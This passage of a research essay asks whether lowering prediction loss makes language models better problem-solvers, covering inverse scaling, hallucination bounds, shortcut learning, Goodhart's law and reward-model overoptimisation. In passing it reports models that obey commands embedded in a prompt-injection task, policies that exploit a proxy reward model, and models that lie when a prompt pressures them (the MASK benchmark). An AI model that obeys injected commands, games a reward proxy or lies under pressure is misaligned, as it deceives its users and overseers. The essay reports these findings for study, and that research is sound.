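Two features of the test exaggerate the effect. It counted a refusal to comment as truthful, so weak models could score well by saying little. Lin and colleagues had also dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 got right, which lowered that model's score in particular. But larger models also did worse when they only had to choose between true and false answers, and the GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend although the questions had not been filtered against them. The strongest evidence came from changing one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. Larger models were more truthful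 on the changed questions, so their failures on the original questions came from misconceptions and not from the form of the question.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a public contest to find more tasks on which models do worse as they grow. The contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, and the models tested covered five orders of magnitude of training compute. One winning task, Memo Trap, asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". The better a model has learned the proverb, the more likely it is to write "fonder" instead.

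*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 contest tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance still fell steadily on only four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and improved throughout on one. Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier task that resembles the real one. On this account, small models can do neither and guess, medium models do the easier task and so reliably give wrong answers, and large models can do the real one. The table gives one task for each of the four causes that McKenzie and colleagues identified.

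| Task | What it asks for | Suspected cause of failure | PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | A new ending to a famous phrase | Strong memory of the original | Worse, then slightly better | Worse than every GPT-3 model |
| Modus Tollens | Whether "no dog" implies "no pet", if every pet is a dog | Imitation of a human fallacy | Worse, then better | Nearly perfect |
| Into the Unknown | Which new fact would help explain an event | An easier task, matching words in the prompt | Steadily worse | Good |
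| Hindsight Neglect | Whether a bet was wise, given its odds | Examples in which every wise bet happened to win | Worse, then much better | Good |

On Memo Trap and Modus Tollens, accuracy fell and then rose as PaLM models got larger, but the largest model was still less accurate than the smallest. The opposite happened on one task in the contest, Prompt Injection. Models got better at repeating a sentence without obeying commands inside it, up to about 10^21 operations of training compute, and then got worse. This resembles the pattern that Millidge imagines, but it probably happened because larger models had become better at following commands, including the ones they were supposed to ignore.

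PaLM had become steadily worse with scale on four tasks, and one worked example in the prompt was enough to stop the decline on all of them. The example taught PaLM little about logic or proverbs and mainly showed which task the user meant, so much of the failure came from PaLM not using abilities it already had. The contest also set out to find failures, so it shows that better prediction can make a model worse at a task but doesn't measure how often this happens. No entry won the larger prizes, partly because none showed convincingly that its failure had serious consequences.

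TruthfulQA has also become easier for language models. Wei and colleagues cite earlier results in which truthfulness on the test first fell and then rose as models got larger. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters answered 70% of the questions truthfully, though the prompt stressed truthfulness and the judge was different from the one used in 2021. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the test's reference answers are wrong or out of date.

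Inverse scaling hasn't disappeared. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists 13 kinds of question about images, including jigsaws, on which larger models did worse than smaller ones in at least three of four model families. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that small models beat large ones by 66% to 42% on 115 of 1,485 problems, though that margin is partly due to selecting the problems that small models won. As the title indicates, limiting the length of answers puts the large models ahead. If so, the large models already had the ability to solve these problems.

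### Why a well-fitted predictor makes things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a well-fitted base model will state falsehoods even if everything in its training text is true. Suppose the model is completing an obituary of someone whose birthday it has never seen. Obituaries usually give a date, so the best prediction assigns a probability of 1/365 to each day of the year. A model that samples from its predictions will then write a specific date, which will almost always be wrong.

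To make this general, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true and the rest are falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take the quiz if we count it as answering "true" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of possible falsehoods. If T is the number of possible true statements, then

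rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − T/F − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often statements above the threshold occur in the model's writing and how often they occur in real text. Training on prediction tends to make δ small, because a model that gave those statements too much or too little probability could lower its loss by scaling all their probabilities down or up.

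An unknown birthday has one true date and 364 false ones, so T is 1 and F is 364. The model gives no date a probability above 1/364, so it answers "false" every time and gets half the quiz wrong. With δ at zero, the formula implies that at least 99.7% of the dates the model writes will be false. The actual share is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

A model's training text can show roughly how common such gaps are. Alan Turing found that the share of a sample consisting of items seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for models without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". Adding that option does not remove the problem,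 even if the training text uses it often.

Invented birthdays occur because a model's loss is above the floor, so they should become rarer as loss falls. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues note that a perfect predictor trained on unlimited true text would make no false statements. The myths in TruthfulQA, however, are part of the distribution of internet text, so a model at the floor would still repeat them. Better prediction can therefore make a model more truthful on one kind of question and less truthful on another.

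### What different data and further training can change

Kalai and colleagues stress that false statements are inevitable only for base models. A program that answered questions from a table of known answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text very badly. Post-training can move a model some way towards this behaviour, while making it worse at predicting text, and it does reduce the repetition of common misconceptions. But developers also select models by their test scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for saying "I don't know". On a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini by answering nearly everything, although more than three quarters of its answers were wrong.

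Scale does not replace this further training. Across 27 models, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that models trained with more compute knew more facts but were no more honest when a prompt pressured them to lie. Further training can also bring out skills. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by further training the same base model, spelled out the word letter by letter and found the one D.

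The other limit is the training data. Millidge observes that a model trained on random numbers would learn nothing useful, while one trained on a large record of superintelligent work could probably become superintelligent. Nobody has such a record, and training a model to follow instructions does not supply one. The model then predicts what a helpful assistant would say, and such an assistant would say that alignment is an open problem. Reinforcement learning can create some of the missing data from a model's own successful attempts, but only where somebody can tell success from failure. A perfect predictor of today's internet would therefore have abilities it seldom showed and lack others for which the text gave no evidence. Post-training can bring out more of the hidden abilities and new data can add some of the missing ones, so neither gap is a reason to think that lowering loss further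 will stop adding ability.

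## How a model can predict well without learning the underlying rule

A model can reach a low loss without learning the rule that generates its training text. For example, if a text contains many sums, nearly all of them with two-digit numbers, one model might learn to add while another stores the answers to all 8,100 sums of two such numbers and guesses at anything larger. Both complete "47 + 38 =" correctly. If one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum, one sum in 100 has larger numbers, and the second model has a loss of 10 bits on each of those, its average loss is only 0.0001 bits per token higher than the first model's. But it would get nearly every answer wrong on a page of accounts with six-digit figures.

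Researchers call the stored answers a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts well in familiar cases and fails in others. As long as new text resembles the training text, a model that stored answers is as useful in practice as one that learned the rule. The difference matters when tasks are unlike the training text, and general problem-solving includes such tasks.

It is hard to tell from a large language model's outputs whether it has learned a rule or a shortcut, so researchers train small models on artificial data whose rule they know. In some of these experiments, a shortcut predicts the data as well as the rule does, so the model can minimize its prediction error without learning the rule. In others, the rule would predict better, but the model doesn't learn it.

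### A path that next-token training does not find

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, has the best-known example of a rule that would lower the loss but that the model doesn't learn in training. The task uses a graph, which is a set of numbered nodes joined by one-way links. Several separate paths lead out from a start node, and the model has to write down the one that ends at a given goal. The prompt lists the links in random order and then gives the start and the goal. For example, the paths might be 7, 3, 9, 4 and 7, 5, 2, 8, with 4 as the goal. An easy method is to work backwards. Only 9 leads to 4, only 3 leads to 9, and 3 comes straight after the start, so the answer is 7, 3, 9, 4.

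During training, the model predicts each token of the answer from the prompt and the correct tokens before it, which is called teacher forcing. When it has to predict 9, it has already received 7 and 3, so it only needs to look up the link that begins at 3. It can then find 4 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works for every node except the one right after the start, where the model has to choose between 3 and 5.

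Once the model has learned the cheat, that choice is the only token left from which it could learn to work backwards. A backward search with one wrong step ends up somewhere arbitrary, so a model that gets three of four steps right has no lower loss than one that gets none right. If there are ten possible operations at each of the four steps, only one of 10,000 combinations lowers the loss.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 random graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large wrote the whole path correctly.

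| Graph | Random choice of path | Ordinary training | Answer hidden during training | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, GPT-2 Large did no better than picking a path at random, and neither did a much smaller transformer or Mamba, which has a different architecture. To check that the cheat was responsible, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained models a random first step. Except on graphs with 20 paths, the models nearly always followed the path from that step to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

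GPT-2 Large did almost perfectly when it learned to write the path from the goal to the start, because every step is then a simple look-up. So the network can carry out the backward method. Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the correct answer with dummy tokens during training, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. This made the cheat impossible, and GPT-2 Large solved three of the five kinds of graph. But the change doesn't work reliably, since the small transformer solved only the simplest graphs this way and Mamba solved none.

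This failure barely raises the average loss. Consider a model that predicts a path of 20 nodes. It assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of two possible first steps, then follows every link correctly. Its loss is 1 bit on the first step and almost none on the others, for an average of about 0.05 bits per node, but it reaches the goal only half the time. The prompt determines the path, so the path's true entropy is zero. But if every model guesses the first step, the usual estimate of the entropy floor will include those 0.05 bits.

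### Predicting several tokens ahead

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on graphs with two paths of five nodes. Models trained to predict the next token again stayed at 50% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to predict the next two tokens at each step, accuracy reached 100% with 500,000 training examples. These models still wrote one token at a time when tested, so the improvement came from the change in training.

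Huang and colleagues proved how this works in a simplified two-layer network. Predicting two tokens ahead means predicting the goal, which trains the first layer to find the goal in the prompt. The second layer can then learn to find the node that leads to it. With next-token training alone, both layers have to learn from one signal that is useful only when both layers are right.

Training models to predict several tokens ahead also helped on other puzzles, though unevenly. In 3-SAT, a model has to set each of several variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when the model learned to predict seven tokens ahead. In Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%. DeepSeek used a form of multi-token prediction to train DeepSeek-V3.

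*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several methods of training a model to look further ahead also made it significantly worse at predicting the next token. If models trained this way plan better than ordinary ones, a developer who chose between the two by next-token loss would pick the worse planner. Nobody has yet shown this trade-off in a large language model, though. Looking further ahead also doesn't guarantee that a model learns the underlying rule. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) warns that such models may still learn shortcuts that bypass the rules of their environment.

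### Why this is not the problem of compounding errors

In an older objection to next-token prediction, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others have argued that small errors add up over a long output, as in janus's arithmetic about tasks with many steps.

This objection assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well and goes wrong only when it builds on its own output. If so, software that checks the output and backs up after a mistake could solve the problem. In the path-finding task, however, the model never learns to predict the first step. Once it has the right first step, it makes very few errors, even on paths of 40 nodes. A checker could still find the right path by making the model try again, but the checker would then be doing the planning. If the path branched in two at each of 20 nodes, there would be about a million routes to try.

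### Orbits without forces

Planetary motion is a natural test of whether good prediction leads to the underlying rule, because astronomers could predict orbits before they could explain them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. His law also applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

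Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence gave the positions of up to ten planets at regular intervals, and the model learned to predict the next positions. On solar systems it had never seen, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that each planet would stay where it was.

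Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned Newton's law by training it further to output the force on a planet. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its output. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One formula contained a single mass and no distance. When the program was instead given the output of a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information.

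Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this failure to how the experiment turned positions into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so at the start of training the model treated neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had only partly learned which positions were close together, and a model without a good measure of distance has little chance of learning a force that depends on distance.

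Liu and colleagues then trained models on coordinates as plain numbers, adding noise so that the models learned to cope with small errors. They measured how accurately they could read the shape of the ellipse and the force from each model's internal activity, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The number of past positions a model used determined whether it resembled Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, or Newton, who explained them by force. With the last 100 positions, the scores were 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. With only the last two, they were about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

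The Kepler-like model also made better predictions, probably because fitting a curve through many points averages out the noise. In this case, lower error went with the less fundamental rule. Still, an ellipse is much more than a shortcut, since it describes the path of any single planet around a sun. It would fail if another star passed nearby, whereas Newton's law would still apply. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian model to handle such cases better, but they did not test this, and a model trained only on systems with one sun might fail too.

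### Boards inside game-playing models

The best evidence that prediction can teach a model more than shortcuts comes from Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on an 8×8 board and flip each other's tiles. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. It received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts what is on each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was highly accurate, so the activity contained a record of the board.

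A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also altered the model's internal activity to represent a different board. The predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the record has a simpler form than the first researchers had thought. The model marks each square as mine, yours or empty, instead of black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test on seven families of models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reported more direct evidence that they learn the board.

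But a model's record of the board may be incomplete. When Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello model to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, yet the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. The model had kept enough information to predict the next move, but not enough to reconstruct every square.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. The model gets a direct training signal to track the squares that affect the next move. Other squares can still matter to later moves, and the loss on those moves also adjusts the model's earlier calculations. The model also uses the same parameters at every position, so a skill it learns for one move carries over to others. These indirect signals explain why the model tracks the other squares at all, and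 the lack of a direct signal helps explain why it tracks them less well. Next-token training can therefore teach a model to compute things that are useful only for later tokens. When Rofin and colleagues blocked the signal from later tokens, models could no longer learn a simple two-step task.

Even an incomplete internal representation of the board can be useful. Vafa and colleagues trained models to identify which player had more tiles, which is not part of predicting moves. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. The evidence from chess is less encouraging. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and found that in most of them, the board state recovered by a probe had no causal role in the model's choice of move.

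### Improbable answers to simple tasks

Large language models also seem to rely partly on rules and partly on how probable the text is. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested them on tasks with exactly one right answer, such as decoding a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The rule works as reliably on a nonsensical sentence as on a sensible one, but the models were more accurate when the right answer was probable text. They were also more accurate at reversing a list of words when the answer was probable.

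Favoring common words is reasonable for a predictor. If a decoded word could be either "house" or "hoise", "house" is the better guess in almost any text. This preference does harm only when the right answer is unusual, as the answer to a new problem may well be. A test made of ordinary sentences will therefore overstate how well a model has learned the decoding rule.

In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained specifically to reason. o1 was still substantially more accurate when the right answer was probable text, and it used more tokens to reach improbable answers. Extra reasoning could help overcome this bias toward probable text, but it did not remove it in o1.

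### What moves a model from shortcuts to rules

More data and larger models seem to help when predicting many of the tokens requires the rule, but to do little when a shortcut predicts all but one. On the two-path graphs, Huang and colleagues increased both the number of examples and the size of the model, and the accuracy of next-token training stayed at 50%. They then used graphs that branched at every node, so that looking up the next link no longer gave the answer. On these graphs, next-token training improved with both data and size, although training to predict several tokens ahead still did better in most settings.

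The chess models show that more data can improve ordinary performance without making a model follow the rules reliably. Balogh and Jelasity had each model play against an opponent that made random legal moves, and counted the games in which the model eventually tried an illegal one. A model trained on next-token prediction with 500,000 random games did so in 95% of games, compared with 67% for one trained on 10 million random games and 11% for one trained on 16 million games between human players. They also built an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Against this opponent, the model trained on 10 million random games tried an illegal move in 97% of games, nearly as often as the model trained on 500,000, which did so in 99.6%. All the models were the same size, so the experiment doesn't show what larger ones would do.

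Variety can matter more than quantity. A table of every sum of two two-digit numbers needs 8,100 entries, while a table for six-digit numbers needs 810 billion, so with enough different sums in the training data, learning addition will be easier for a model than memorizing the table. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found a similar effect in the path-finding task. Small models could learn the task with ordinary next-token training if their examples included paths of different lengths, or goals part of the way along a path. Short paths teach one step of the backward search, and longer paths build on it. The models could still use the Clever Hans cheat on these examples, so Frydenlund argues that the real obstacle was the lack of easier versions of the problem.

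Frydenlund concludes that the original failure depends on unusual details and is weak evidence about more complex planning. This is a strong objection to treating the task as proof that next-token prediction cannot teach planning. But every remedy Frydenlund tried stopped working as the graphs grew, and none of the graphs had more than five paths or 15 nodes per path. In an online *FAQ* about the original work, Nagarajan accepts much of the criticism. He writes that current language models solve the task easily and that he expects training on graphs of mixed complexity to succeed. He also agrees that the striking failure requires paths that never branch, which is not how language works. He still argues that next-token training may waste information in the data and so require more data and compute than it should.

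Nagarajan also thinks that reinforcement learning or written-out reasoning could enable a failing model to solve the task, but he questions whether reinforcement learning can teach a skill the model lacks entirely, especially when rewards are rare. A model that guesses on a graph with two paths earns a reward half the time, which gives it plenty to learn from, but it would almost never earn one on a problem where a guess succeeds once in a billion attempts.

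Language models can also learn rules from text that states them, which the orbit model could not do. Newton's law, for example, appears in many textbooks. Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other moments were poor. This suggests that the models had trouble recognising that a law in their training data applied to those numbers, a problem that further training might fix. However, the test covered only five solar systems, and a prompt that mentioned forces might have changed the result.

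## Goodhart's law applied to prediction loss

A model can use a shortcut to keep its loss low on one task without learning the rule behind it. A broader claim, that harder optimisation will widen the gap between low loss and problem-solving ability across everything a model learns from prediction, rests on Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains how the collapse happens or how bad it will be. The popular version fits both a proxy that falls a little behind its target and one that ends up working against it. To apply the law to prediction loss, we need to know how the failure would happen.

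### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and its target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A school that uses exam scores as a proxy for understanding could run into all four.

If a school admits the students with the highest test scores, it selects partly for luck on the day as well as for understanding. Those students will understand less, on average, than their scores suggest, though still more than students with lower scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart and argue that no imperfect proxy can avoid it. Prediction loss is an imperfect proxy for problem-solving, because a model can also lower its loss by learning more surnames or by judging more exactly how often people write "however" instead of "but". When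 developers try many designs and keep the one with the lowest loss, they partly select for skills like these.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. A student who scores 90% on a test probably understands more than one who scores 50%, but the difference between 99% and 100% may be a single careless mistake. Sometimes the relationship fails because people estimated it from too narrow a range, for example by fitting a straight line to part of a curve. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as it does between height and wind speed above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Either could happen with prediction loss. Researchers know how ability varies with loss only over the losses that models have reached so far, and the patterns that models have yet to learn may differ in kind from those they have already learned.

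In causal Goodhart, somebody improves the proxy without improving the target, like a teacher who raises students' marks without teaching them more. More training compute makes models better at both prediction and problem-solving, so lower loss goes with greater ability across models of different sizes. But a developer can also lower the loss by adding training text that resembles the test text. If the test text is mostly news, adding ten more years of newspapers will lower the loss but may not improve the model's algebra. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' claim that equal perplexity means equal ability avoids this problem only because it is limited to models trained on the same data.

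Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with goals of its own, such as students who cheat. In a story that may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Pretraining has no obvious party of this kind, since hardly anybody who wrote the held-out text was trying to mislead a language model, and the model can't change what they wrote. But if investors or regulators judged companies by their loss figures, the companies would have a reason to choose test text on which their models had low loss.

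### When selection stops helping

The severity of regressional Goodhart depends on the error. Let U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the target and X is the error. Suppose that V and X are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a candidate with U = u, V and X have the same expected value because they have the same distribution, and the two expected values must add up to u, so each is u/2. If the variances differ, the expected value of V is u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

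The target thus improves by only half as much as the proxy, but it keeps improving as the proxy does. Picking the candidate with the highest proxy score U out of 1,000 gives an expected target value V of about 2.3, compared with 3.2 when picking by V directly.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign and proves that, as selection gets stricter, the correlation between proxy and target among the selected candidates approaches zero, even though the target keeps rising. In the example, the correlation is 0.71 among all candidates. Among those with U above 4, about one in 430, it falls to 0.27, yet their average V is 2.2. Someone who studied only these candidates might conclude that the proxy had almost stopped working.

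The outcome is very different if X has a heavy tail, meaning the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose V is still standard normal, but the probability that X exceeds x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. The table compares the average V of the selected candidates under the two kinds of error.

| Candidates selected | Average V with normal error | Average V with heavy-tailed error |
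|---|---|---|
| U above 2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| U above 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| U above 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| U above 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

If the error X is normal, a U of 10 most likely comes from V and X being about 5 each. If X is heavy-tailed, it exceeds 10 once in 1,000 draws, while V exceeds 5 only about three times in 10 million. Nearly every candidate with U above 10 therefore has a large X and a V close to average. As a result, mild selection for high U raises the average V, but stronger selection brings it back down.

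*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. If X has a heavy tail and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, V returns to its unselected average as selection gets ever harder. If the tail of X is light enough and V has no upper limit, V rises without limit. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which introduced these results, warns against assuming a normal distribution by default, because its tails are much lighter than those of most real quantities.

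Both results assume that V and X are independent, which they seldom are. One reader of the essay objected that proxies usually fail because they behave differently in different circumstances. For example, smiling faces are a good sign of happy people until the world contains more smiling dolls than people. Kwa and colleagues give their own counterexample, in which X varies widely when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The highest values of U then all come from candidates with V no higher than 1, so V stops improving even though X has a light tail. (They put the limit of V at 0, but selection favours the top of the range, so it should be 1.) Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a worse case, in which the largest errors occur where the target is smallest, so selection drives the target to its minimum.

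### What the error would be for text

For text prediction, U would be the negative of a model's loss. V would be the part of U that comes from skills useful for solving problems, and X would be the part that comes from everything else, such as knowing surnames, punctuation and how people phrase things. The division is rough, since knowing a surname can also help solve a problem.

X can't have a heavy tail here, because loss has a floor. A model that is 0.3 bits per token above the entropy floor can gain at most 0.3 bits from V and X together, and to reach the floor it must gain everything available from both. So unlike the proxy in the last column of the table, loss can't improve indefinitely through error alone.

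Even with the floor, loss could fall for a long time before reasoning had to improve. In an earlier example, hard reasoning was worth 0.005 bits per token. If the model has that much left to gain from reasoning, it can achieve 98% of the remaining reduction in loss without reasoning any better. The last 2% would require better reasoning, but achieving it might take more compute than anyone can buy, in which case problem-solving ability would level off while loss kept falling.

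V and X also depend on each other. Both tend to increase as developers scale up, because a larger model has room for more skills and more trivia. In a model of fixed size, though, parameters used for one are unavailable for the other, and training will favour trivia wherever it saves more bits. A small model trained for a very long time might lose some ability this way. A larger model faces less of this tradeoff, so scaling up optimises prediction harder but also weakens one reason for prediction to diverge from ability.

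The theorems are also limited because they treat optimisation as picking from a set of finished candidates, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges. Training instead adjusts one model in small steps and favours some solutions over others for reasons unrelated to their score. The theorems can show which outcomes are possible, but we need experiments to learn which ones occur.

### Over-optimised reward models

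The clearest measurements of Goodhart's law in language models come from post-training. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise a language model to score highly on it. The reward model is a proxy for the actual target, people's preferences.

Tracking those preferences through a long experiment would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.

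They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The alternative was reinforcement learning, with the proxy's score as the reward. To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. Its square root is d in these formulas, which fitted the gold scores well:

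best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The original model has a gold score of zero. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

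Optimising against better proxies did less harm. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Optimising a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion did not make overoptimisation worse, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

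Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed error can't explain these curves, because the gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. As optimisation continues, the answers become less like those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that the formulas may fail for models that can.

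Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, so heavy tails are probably not the cause. They suggest instead that error and quality were not independent in the earlier experiments, because features that wrongly raise a proxy score may also make an answer worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Overoptimization still occurs in these methods because the proxy is implicit in the language model's own probabilities. Correcting for answer length did not reduce it and may have made it worse.

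Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the amount of preference data matters. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and √(log M) rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. Plain log M fitted almost as well in several tests, so the exact form is uncertain. In their theory, developers can optimise only as far as their information about the target allows. The safe divergence grows with log M, and going further risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

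### Why loss is harder to fool

A reward model is trained to imitate judgments from a limited number of examples, so it makes mistakes that another network can exploit. Prediction loss comes from a formula applied to existing text, so a model can't improve its score with long answers or a confident tone. It can lower its loss on a held-out document only by giving more probability to the words that appear there. Held-out text also stays the same throughout training, whereas the answers in Gao and colleagues' experiments drifted away from the kind the proxy reward model was trained on.

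Goodhart's law applies to the loss on the training text, because a model can lower that loss by memorising the text. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) counts such overfitting as an instance of the law.

Held-out text exposes memorising, but memorising is only part of the problem. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) lists three reasons why a trained model falls short of its objective: the network may be unable to represent the best solution, the training data are only a sample, and training stops before it finds the best available parameters. In pretraining, all three raise the loss on new text, so developers can see their combined effect and reduce it. A fourth problem, misspecification, would remain even without the other three, because the objective differs from what the developers want. Millidge's argument implies that a perfect predictor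 would still repeat common myths. It could also lack skills that rarely appear in writing.

Maier and colleagues also note that a widely used model changes the world its data come from. If AI systems write a growing share of the web, and their text is easier to predict than people's, loss on fresh web text could fall without any gain in ability. Developers could avoid this by testing every model on the same old documents, but the longer they use them, the more likely copies are to end up in the training data.

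### Perplexity, benchmarks and a limit on optimisation

In March 2025 the AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis applied Goodhart's law to pretraining in *A Bear Case*. The essay accepts that the scaling laws hold but objects that they "measure perplexity, not general intelligence/real-world usefulness". Ruthenis expected pretraining to keep improving models, but in ways less and less related to general intelligence. As evidence, the essay cites GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, two large models released shortly before, which seemed only slightly better than their predecessors.

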